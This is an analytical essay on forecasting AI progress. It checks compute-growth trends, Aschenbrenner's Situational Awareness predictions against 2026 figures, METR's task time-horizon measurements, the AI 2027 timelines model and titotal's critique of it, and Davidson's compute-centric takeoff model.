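OpenAI thought the compute used in the largest training runs could keep doubling every 3.4 months for several more years. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". By OpenAI's own figures, though, a single training run would need that whole budget by 2023 if costs rose in step with compute. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars, and going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings (a factor of 200,000), or five years at 3.4 months each.

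Within two months, Carey (2018) raised the problem of sustaining such growth in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Lohn and Musser (2022) then estimated its cost in *AI and Compute*. At Google's rental prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450, which put GPT-3 at $1.65 million or somewhat more. If the trend held, a training run at the end of 2021 would use just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. The cost would match that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and exceed US GDP in June 2026. The last date is easy to reproduce, since a GDP of about $26 trillion is 58,000 times $450 million, or 15.8 doublings, which take four and a half years.

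Cheaper computing would delay the limit only slightly. The cost of a training run passes GDP in November 2026 if the price of computing halves every four years, and in May 2027 if it halves every two years. Lohn and Musser also checked the supply of chips. They guessed, generously, that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and found that by the end of 2025 a single run would occupy all of them for three years. A supply ten times larger would postpone that by only a year, because the computing used grows about tenfold a year. Rough estimates of the ceiling are therefore good enough for this kind of check.

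They expected the trend to break within two or three years at most, if it had not already. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that it had already broken. The computing power used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. The years OpenAI had studied were unusual because large increases were still affordable. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips, and a project a few years later used 800. A laboratory could make that 400-fold increase for a few million dollars, but repeating it would cost billions.

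Growth then settled at a slower rate. In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute had doubled every six months since deep learning began, and it later estimated that compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Its current estimate, in *Trends in AI* (2026), is fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. If the 2018 trend had continued, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, roughly 700 times less.

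The cost check showed that growth in compute had to slow, but it couldn't give the new rate. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised American policymakers to put talent ahead of computing power. Yet Grok 4 used more than 1,500 times the compute of GPT-3, so a reader who took "unsustainable" to mean that scaling was nearly over would have been badly wrong.

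### Adding up orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is his test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he bases the forecast on adding up orders of magnitude. He argues that a second jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would reach AGI.

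| Term | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 | Past estimated from public data; future judged from the trend, investment plans and rumours |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | Trend measured on image classifiers and published language models; its use for later models judged |
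| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 | Sum of the two rows above |
| "Unhobbling" | Raw model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent | Judged, and left out of the sum |
| Ability | Preschooler to smart high-school student | High-school student to expert | Judged by analogy |

The best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is on the high side. If algorithms contribute 2, compute has to contribute 3, the top of its range. Aschenbrenner calls a compute increase of 2 very likely and one of 3 only plausible. His yearly rates of half an order of magnitude each for compute and algorithms give a total of 4 over the four years he mentions, or nearly 5 from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027.

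He uses "unhobbling" to mean getting more out of an existing model, for instance by letting it reason at length or use tools. He reports that reasoning step by step can improve results on mathematics problems more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and that a survey of such techniques found gains of 5- to 30-fold on many benchmarks. He also cites a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play substituted for 1 order of magnitude more in training. If language models behaved the same way, letting them reason 10,000 times longer would be worth about 3 orders of magnitude more training compute. The total doesn't include this gain, although it is as large as his highest figure for compute.

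He acknowledges that his estimates are uncertain. He says progress could stall if developers run out of training data, and that unhobbling may not go far enough. He also has a financial stake in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that he now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund built on the essay's principles.

### The forecasts for 2026

A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, converts the compute trend into amounts of chips, money and electricity. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was then standard for training. People who checked the essay's forecasts in the first half of 2026 generally found compute on track, investment ahead of schedule and revenue behind. Figures from late 2026 change the assessment of revenue.

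| Forecast for 2026 | Figure in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute growing about threefold a year | About fivefold a year since 2020 | On track |
| Largest training cluster of about 1 million H100-equivalents | Largest data centre at 1.5 million | Roughly met |
| About 1 gigawatt of power for that cluster | Largest data centres approaching 1 gigawatt | Roughly met |
| World AI investment of about $500 billion a year | Approaching $1 trillion a year | Exceeded |
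| A large technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Anthropic at $81 billion a year at the end of October | Late, but close |

The compute grade depends on incomplete data. Grok 4 used about 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, which was on schedule for mid-2025, but no larger run was publicly known a year later. The cluster grade is generous because Aschenbrenner was describing training clusters, while the largest data centre belongs to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other companies. His next milestone, a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents around 2028, looks harder to reach. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million in January of that year.

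The evidence on electricity as a whole is thin. Aschenbrenner expected AI's worldwide demand to equal 5 per cent of American generation in 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to May 2026, cites an estimate that data centres' grid power grew 22 per cent in 2025, but that estimate includes data centres that don't run AI. The scorecard also lists more than 250 gigawatts of planned American gas plants, but plans are weak evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis has criticised reports that treat unfounded gigawatt-scale announcements as fact.

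Revenue looked like Aschenbrenner's clearest miss in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was around $20 billion. By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Aschenbrenner had extrapolated from OpenAI's run rate, which reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. Doubling every six months from there gives a little over $80 billion at the end of October 2026, close to Anthropic's figure. It gives $100 billion around the end of the year, so his rule was more accurate than the mid-2026 date he derived from it.

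The match makes his forecast look somewhat better than it was. He was writing about companies such as Google and Microsoft, and anyone who picks the fastest-growing company afterwards will find a better fit. Run rates also exceed the revenue actually earned. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, gives a quarterly figure equivalent to $67 billion a year, below the $81 billion run rate in Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. Ehsan also points to a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply. When revenue grows this fast, a forecast's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the date it is checked. If revenue doubles every six months, a forecast that comes true six months late is twice the actual figure on its due date.

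### Running the check on today's trend

Anyone can repeat Lohn and Musser's check on a new trend, using a starting point, a growth rate, and conversions into money, power and chips. The simplified version below starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and assumes that compute grows fivefold a year.

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. Aschenbrenner estimates about $25,000 for each chip and about the same again for its share of the rest of the cluster, which puts the hardware cost at some $7 billion. He prefers the cost of building a cluster to the rental price of one run, because nobody can rent the largest clusters for three months and developers also need them for experiments. Epoch AI reports that computing power per dollar improves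 49 per cent a year, so if the computing power used in training grows fivefold a year, the cost grows by a factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, a year. A cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents that draws about 1 gigawatt uses about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Mid-year | Training run, FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | $7 billion | 0.1 gigawatts |
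| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.6 million | $80 billion | 2.5 gigawatts |
| 2029 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 90 million | $900 billion | 63 gigawatts |
| 2031 | 7.8 × 10^30 | 2.3 billion | $10 trillion | 1,600 gigawatts |

The 2029 cluster in the table would cost nearly as much as current annual global investment in AI. The 2031 cluster would need more than three times the electricity the United States generates. The trend can therefore plausibly continue to 2029 but almost certainly not to 2031, and chips would have to use vastly less power to change that conclusion. Epoch AI expects the trend to last through 2030, which is about the latest date consistent with these estimates.

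At the 2026 price of about $34,000 per H100-equivalent, $1 trillion a year buys 30 million of these chips. A training run on the trend line in mid-2026 would use 2.4 per cent of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run's share doubles every year and passes 100 per cent in late 2031. Leading developers' computing power has so far grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, Epoch AI points out, their computing power can grow only as fast as total production, and speeding up production from a base near $1 trillion a year would require dramatic economic changes.

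The check should also include anything that has been adding to growth but can't continue. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth falls to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. In the table, lengthening each run from 100 days to nine months divides all three bills by 2.7, which extends the trend by less than a year.

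These dates are less certain than Lohn and Musser's because the trend is slower. A tenfold error in the starting cost would have moved their date for costs reaching GDP by 11 months, but here it moves the date for reaching any spending limit by almost two years.

### From computing power to ability

Forecasts of inputs have been fairly accurate. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model they called GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated that the real GPT-4 took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Aschenbrenner. Chip orders and construction plans also commit companies to spending years ahead. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030.

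No comparable record exists for predicting how much computing power or spending a specific level of AI ability requires. *On AI and Compute* describes how two people drew different conclusions from OpenAI's 2018 compute trend. Ryan Carey thought that growing compute would soon pass some promising milestones. Ben Garfinkel argued that if recent progress had needed such huge increases in compute, each increase must be producing less progress than people thought.

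Aschenbrenner relies on a comparison with schoolchildren, which he calls "highly imperfect". GPT-4 performed like a smart high-school student in examinations, but by his own account it could think coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes, far less than a high-school student can. A forecaster who measured progress by how long a model could think coherently would have judged GPT-4 to be much further from the level of an AI researcher.

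The projected date of AGI depends on that choice. At one order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's release, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude closes in early 2028 and a gap of 8 in 2031. A gap of 12 would close in 2035 at the same pace, but it could take decades if growth slows as much as Aschenbrenner expects after the early 2030s, once spending has reached its limits. He acknowledges that the real uncertainty is how many orders of magnitude AGI needs, which adding up the trends does not reduce.

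The term he left out of the sum has since become very important. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Training compute grew at a roughly constant rate, so a perfect forecast of compute would not have predicted the acceleration.

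## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasters who extend the trend in METR's time horizon don't have to convert computing power into ability. The best-known forecast based on this trend is the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. The trend has continued since METR published it in March 2025, and at a faster pace than METR first reported. But the forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on the horizon AI has to reach, and neither can be determined from the data.

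### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form the curve is

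p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points imply a b of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should manage about a quarter of 8-hour tasks and 9 per cent of 40-hour ones.

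METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less.

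Errors in the human timings affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that no human completed. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months on a trend that doubles every four months. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

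### A doubling time that depends on the period

METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time is easy to reproduce. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes six years later. That 1,500-fold increase is 10.6 doublings, or one every 6.8 months. METR noted that growth might have been faster since 2024, but it had only six data points for that period.

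METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates. METR removed 15 flawed tasks and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each new doubling time, to get from the 5.3 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to a working month of 160 hours.

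| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 14 months |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the new figure in the top row uses their old scores.)

The choice of period therefore moves the date by a year and a half. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new tasks made the recent trend steeper, although the models were the same, because they lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more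 than those of early ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction lowered some of the recent figures by up to 20 per cent.

Part of the acceleration may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then. In the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes on the revised scale, to Opus 4.5, the horizon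 doubled 2.4 times, or once every 3.7 months.

Forecasters disagreed about whether this pace would last. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which developers could expand quickly only until it took up a large share of their computing budget. By contrast, a forecaster at METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that their forecasts for 2026 seemed much too conservative within about a month of making them. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of that year.

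The slowdown had not happened by late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is almost three doublings from the 5.3 hours of Opus 4.5, which was released less than a year earlier.

By then METR's tasks had nearly reached the limit of what they could measure. A set of tasks can locate the 50 per cent point only if it contains plenty of tasks that the model fails, and in May 2026 METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the range by adding much longer tasks. The week-long horizon comes from this enlarged set, so it is only roughly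 comparable with the earlier figures.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the METR trend to predict when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. To meet their definition, the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

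Their simpler method, "time-horizon-extension", extends the trend in the horizon from its March 2025 level to the level a superhuman coder would need. It uses horizons at 80 per cent success and measures them in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Central value | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | None |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
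| Horizon needed, Eli Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, Nikola Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Shrinkage of each doubling time on the superexponential curve | 10% | None |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven months for the whole period, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark. There is much less evidence for the thresholds. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably automate large coding projects. He then raised the threshold to ten years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed weren't the best experts. Jurkovic pointed out that those people had a horizon of only about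 90 minutes on METR's measure, and judged that an AI with a one-month horizon could already automate much of AI research.

The remaining choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to an exponential, 45 per cent to a superexponential in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent to a curve that slows down. Jurkovic gave 50 per cent to the exponential, 40 per cent to the superexponential and 10 per cent to the slowing curve.

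A simplified reconstruction needs only the number of doublings in task length. Ten doublings increase the length from 15 minutes to 256 hours, close to Jurkovic's threshold, and sixteen increase it to about eight working years, close to Lifland's. On the exponential curve, ten doublings take 45 months, ending in December 2028, and sixteen take 72 months, ending in March 2031. On the superexponential curve, ten take 29 months, ending in August 2027, and sixteen take 37 months, ending in April 2028. The full model also adds time for cost and speed, subtracts the companies' internal lead, and includes a speed-up from AI's help with research. With these adjustments, both forecasters' median dates fell in 2027.

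### A curve that reaches infinity

The most damaging point in the June 2025 critique by titotal, a computational physicist, takes a few lines of algebra. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, then n doublings take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

With d at 4.5 months, this equals 45 × (1 − 0.9^n). As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months without passing it. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028. The starting horizon and the threshold affect only n, so they cannot push the date past December 2028. In general, the limit is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage.

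| Shrinkage per doubling | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 16 doublings | Limit in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 45 | 72 | None |
| 5% | 36 | 50 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland and Jurkovic gave the 10 per cent figure no range and did not explain where it came from. Yet how much their other disagreements matter depends on it. Their thresholds for a superhuman coder are six doublings apart, a 64-fold difference in task length. Those doublings add 27 months on the exponential curve but only 7 on the superexponential one. Much of the agreement on 2027 therefore came from the curve, but a reader could easily have thought the result was robust because two forecasters with very different thresholds had both reached it.

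A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had tested the simulation by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI that far behind needs about 36 extra doublings, which would add 13 years to the exponential forecast but delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months on the superexponential curve. The simulation's most likely date stayed in the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs used one of the other curves.

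As titotal acknowledged, a curve that reaches infinity can still be a good approximation over a limited range. But it needs evidence within that range, and here there was little. METR had tried a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity, on its data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. titotal then fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

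In their remaining argument, which is conceptual, Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills for a longer one. Under the 10 per cent rule, the later step takes 37 per cent less time. titotal doubted that this argument holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer of them for long projects than for short ones. titotal also pointed out that, under the rule, the horizon would eventually rise from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too short for much new data, hardware or staff to arrive.

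Lifland and Jurkovic had offered another argument, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If GPT-4 was released months after it was trained and later models were not, more time passed between training them than between releasing them, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

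Lifland replied to the nanosecond test that users should not change the starting horizon alone. He argued that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, so a user who starts from a tiny one should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. This is a reasonable defence of his beliefs, but the April code did not link the two inputs, so a sensitivity analysis that varied one input at a time would have given a misleading answer.

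### The speed-up term and the second method

Even the model's exponential curve was superexponential in practice, because the simulation also let AI accelerate its own development. Algorithmic progress began at about 1.1 times its normal rate and rose to 5.5 times (Jurkovic) or 8.5 times (Lifland) when the superhuman coder arrived.

titotal ran this term as a backcast to 2022. It implied that AI progress at the start of 2025 was 66 per cent faster than three years earlier, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug that accounts for the problem. They had meant only the extra speed, the part above 1, to grow exponentially. On Lifland's numbers, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder should have been

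0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 + 1 = 1.87

but the code calculated

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

The multiplier was meant to fall towards 1 going back in time, but the faulty formula made it fall towards zero, which is why the backcast looked wrong. The bug had moved the model's median by about nine months.

Lifland put more weight on a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 3 for handling several projects and specialised skills, 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. At the 2024 pace of progress, these total about 42 months, compared with 33 for Jurkovic's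 estimates and 75 for those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Disagreements over the inputs therefore showed up in the results, as they had not with the superexponential curve. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

titotal objected that the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which drew the starting date from each forecaster's own range. The fit put the date in 2026, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal also found that, without an assumed maximum score, the fitted curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland had a good answer to that point, since METR's reference solutions already scored about twice as high. The gaps themselves are harder to judge. They describe abilities of systems that did not exist, and apart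 from the trends in horizons and costs, the forecasters had little data on how quickly AI closes them.

### What the forecasters changed

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, paid titotal $500 for finding errors and said they would correct the errors. They did not accept the larger criticism, arguing that a forecast using only well-measured quantities would leave out factors they considered important, and that an imperfect model could still be the best available. Lifland agreed that the choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary. But he calculated that a reader who ruled out built-in acceleration and accepted the rest of the model should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10 per cent.

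He had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. Allowing for diminishing returns to research added 13 months, and making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones added another 5. Giving the 10 per cent figure a range, the lack of which titotal considered a glaring omission, moved the median by only a month. A range that extends both ways can change the extremes of a forecast while leaving the middle almost unchanged, and it does not remove the infinity. The project's later median of November 2029 is another nine months later, the same size as the effect of the bug. At the end of 2025 the project replaced the whole model with a new one, the AI Futures Model.

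Lifland explained that the team had drawn the best-known graph of the forecast separately from the simulation. They chose a curve on which each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, so that it would reach a superhuman coder at about the time the scenario required. The curve showed an 80 per cent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August 2025, a reader of tdo's post took the result as strong evidence against the model. But it was evidence against the drawn curve, which Lifland conceded was far from a typical run of the simulation, even among runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

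Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the project by objecting that titotal's critique called the models bad in its title. He said this serves to lower the forecast's standing and does little to help readers understand its faults. One reader replied that *AI 2027* had itself used publicity and storytelling to raise the standing of short timelines, though neither complaint affects the algebra.

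The argument did show how the model related to the scenario. Kokotajlo recalled that 2027 had started as his own median, based on arguments about training AI agents and on a crude early version of the second method. Later modelling and new evidence pushed his median to 2028 before publication, although 2027 was still his single most likely year. The team considered moving the story back by about a year but decided against it, because rewriting would have taken a lot of time and barely changed the implications. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 implausible. The model was unlikely to do that, because the superexponential curve makes every answer early. Lifland estimated that the model had received about 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario. Almost none of the scenario's reviewers looked at the write-up, and nobody raised the problems that titotal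 later found.

### Twenty months of data

Results up to November 2026 give a rough test of the horizon curves. This simplified calculation leaves out the speed-up term and starts from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. After 20 months, the plain seven-month doubling trend gives 1.8 hours, the model's exponential curve 5.4 hours and its superexponential curve 12 hours. The reported horizon of a working week is a 50 per cent horizon. METR originally found 80 per cent horizons to be about a fifth as long, which would put the 80 per cent horizon at about 8 hours.

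The forecasters were therefore right to expect faster growth than METR's headline figure, and following titotal's advice to estimate the long-run trend would have produced a worse forecast. The data do not favour either of their curves, since 8 hours falls between the two. The conversion from 50 per cent to 80 per cent horizons is also uncertain. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed in early 2026 that 80 per cent horizons had begun to grow more slowly than 50 per cent ones. If the ratio between them has reached ten, the result is 4 hours, which is below both curves. August 2027 will provide a clearer test, because the curves will then be more than tenfold apart.

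### Easy checking and hard judgement

All of these figures describe METR's tasks, and horizons on other tasks are very different. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50 per cent horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He put this at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, having expected about 4 times. In his own trials, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two very large software projects, but only a few days' to just over a week's worth on a hard AI research task.

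Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own tests and keep revising until the software passes them, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result. This also gives some support to the disputed curve, because an agent that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can keep working on a task of almost any length. Greenblatt thinks growth on these tasks is already well into the superexponential range. He does not think this about AI research as a whole, where checking a result often takes an expensive experiment or good judgement.

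On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, Greenblatt estimated horizons at a third to a half of METR's figure. His easiest and hardest categories therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or about two years of progress at a doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland had set his threshold by multiplying six months by 20 to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Multiplying by 2 or 3 instead, in line with Greenblatt's estimate, would lower the threshold to 12 to 18 months. The exponential curve would reach it roughly three doublings, or about a year, earlier. However, the gap Greenblatt observed for 2026 models may not stay the same as tasks get longer.

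METR's November update covered work that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test and judging arguments are a large part of research, and a time horizon measured on checkable tasks doesn't predict when AI will be able to do either.

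## Modelling how fast AI would improve once it does AI research

Horizon curves describe AI's progress while people still do most of the research. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI that capable took about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. Researchers use takeoff models to estimate how much faster such a workforce would make progress, and whether it would soon run short of easy ideas or of chips for experiments.

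### Davidson's compute-centric model

The best-known of these models, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), extends Cotra's framework. Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the 20 per cent threshold could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

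The core calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the gap in training computation between partial and full automation. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10^36 FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms, in line with Cotra's estimates, and that 20 per cent automation takes 10^32. He admits that his evidence for this gap of 4 orders of magnitude is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would then be 5 orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10 per cent larger is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would have 120 more if the relationship held that far. Training a model ten times larger might take only 100 times the computation. He considers anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

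To estimate the speed, he first assumes that AI gives no help. Effective compute then grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still increase their share of the world's chips, and by 0.4 afterwards. At the average rate of about 0.5, crossing the gap takes 8 years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives 12 years, or 5 if AI also does part of the research and raises economic output.

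To model that help, Davidson assumes that when AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks, people move to the rest. That multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). Running more AI on the automated tasks raises it further, up to a ceiling set by the tasks people still do:

1 / (1 − x) ≤ speed-up ≤ 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative and describes how well extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3, so automating half of the tasks speeds research up 2- to 8-fold, and automating three quarters speeds it up 4- to 64-fold. If ρ were −1, the exponent would be 2, and the maximum speed-up from automating three quarters of the tasks would fall from 64-fold to 16-fold. Davidson had only loosely relevant evidence for choosing between such values.

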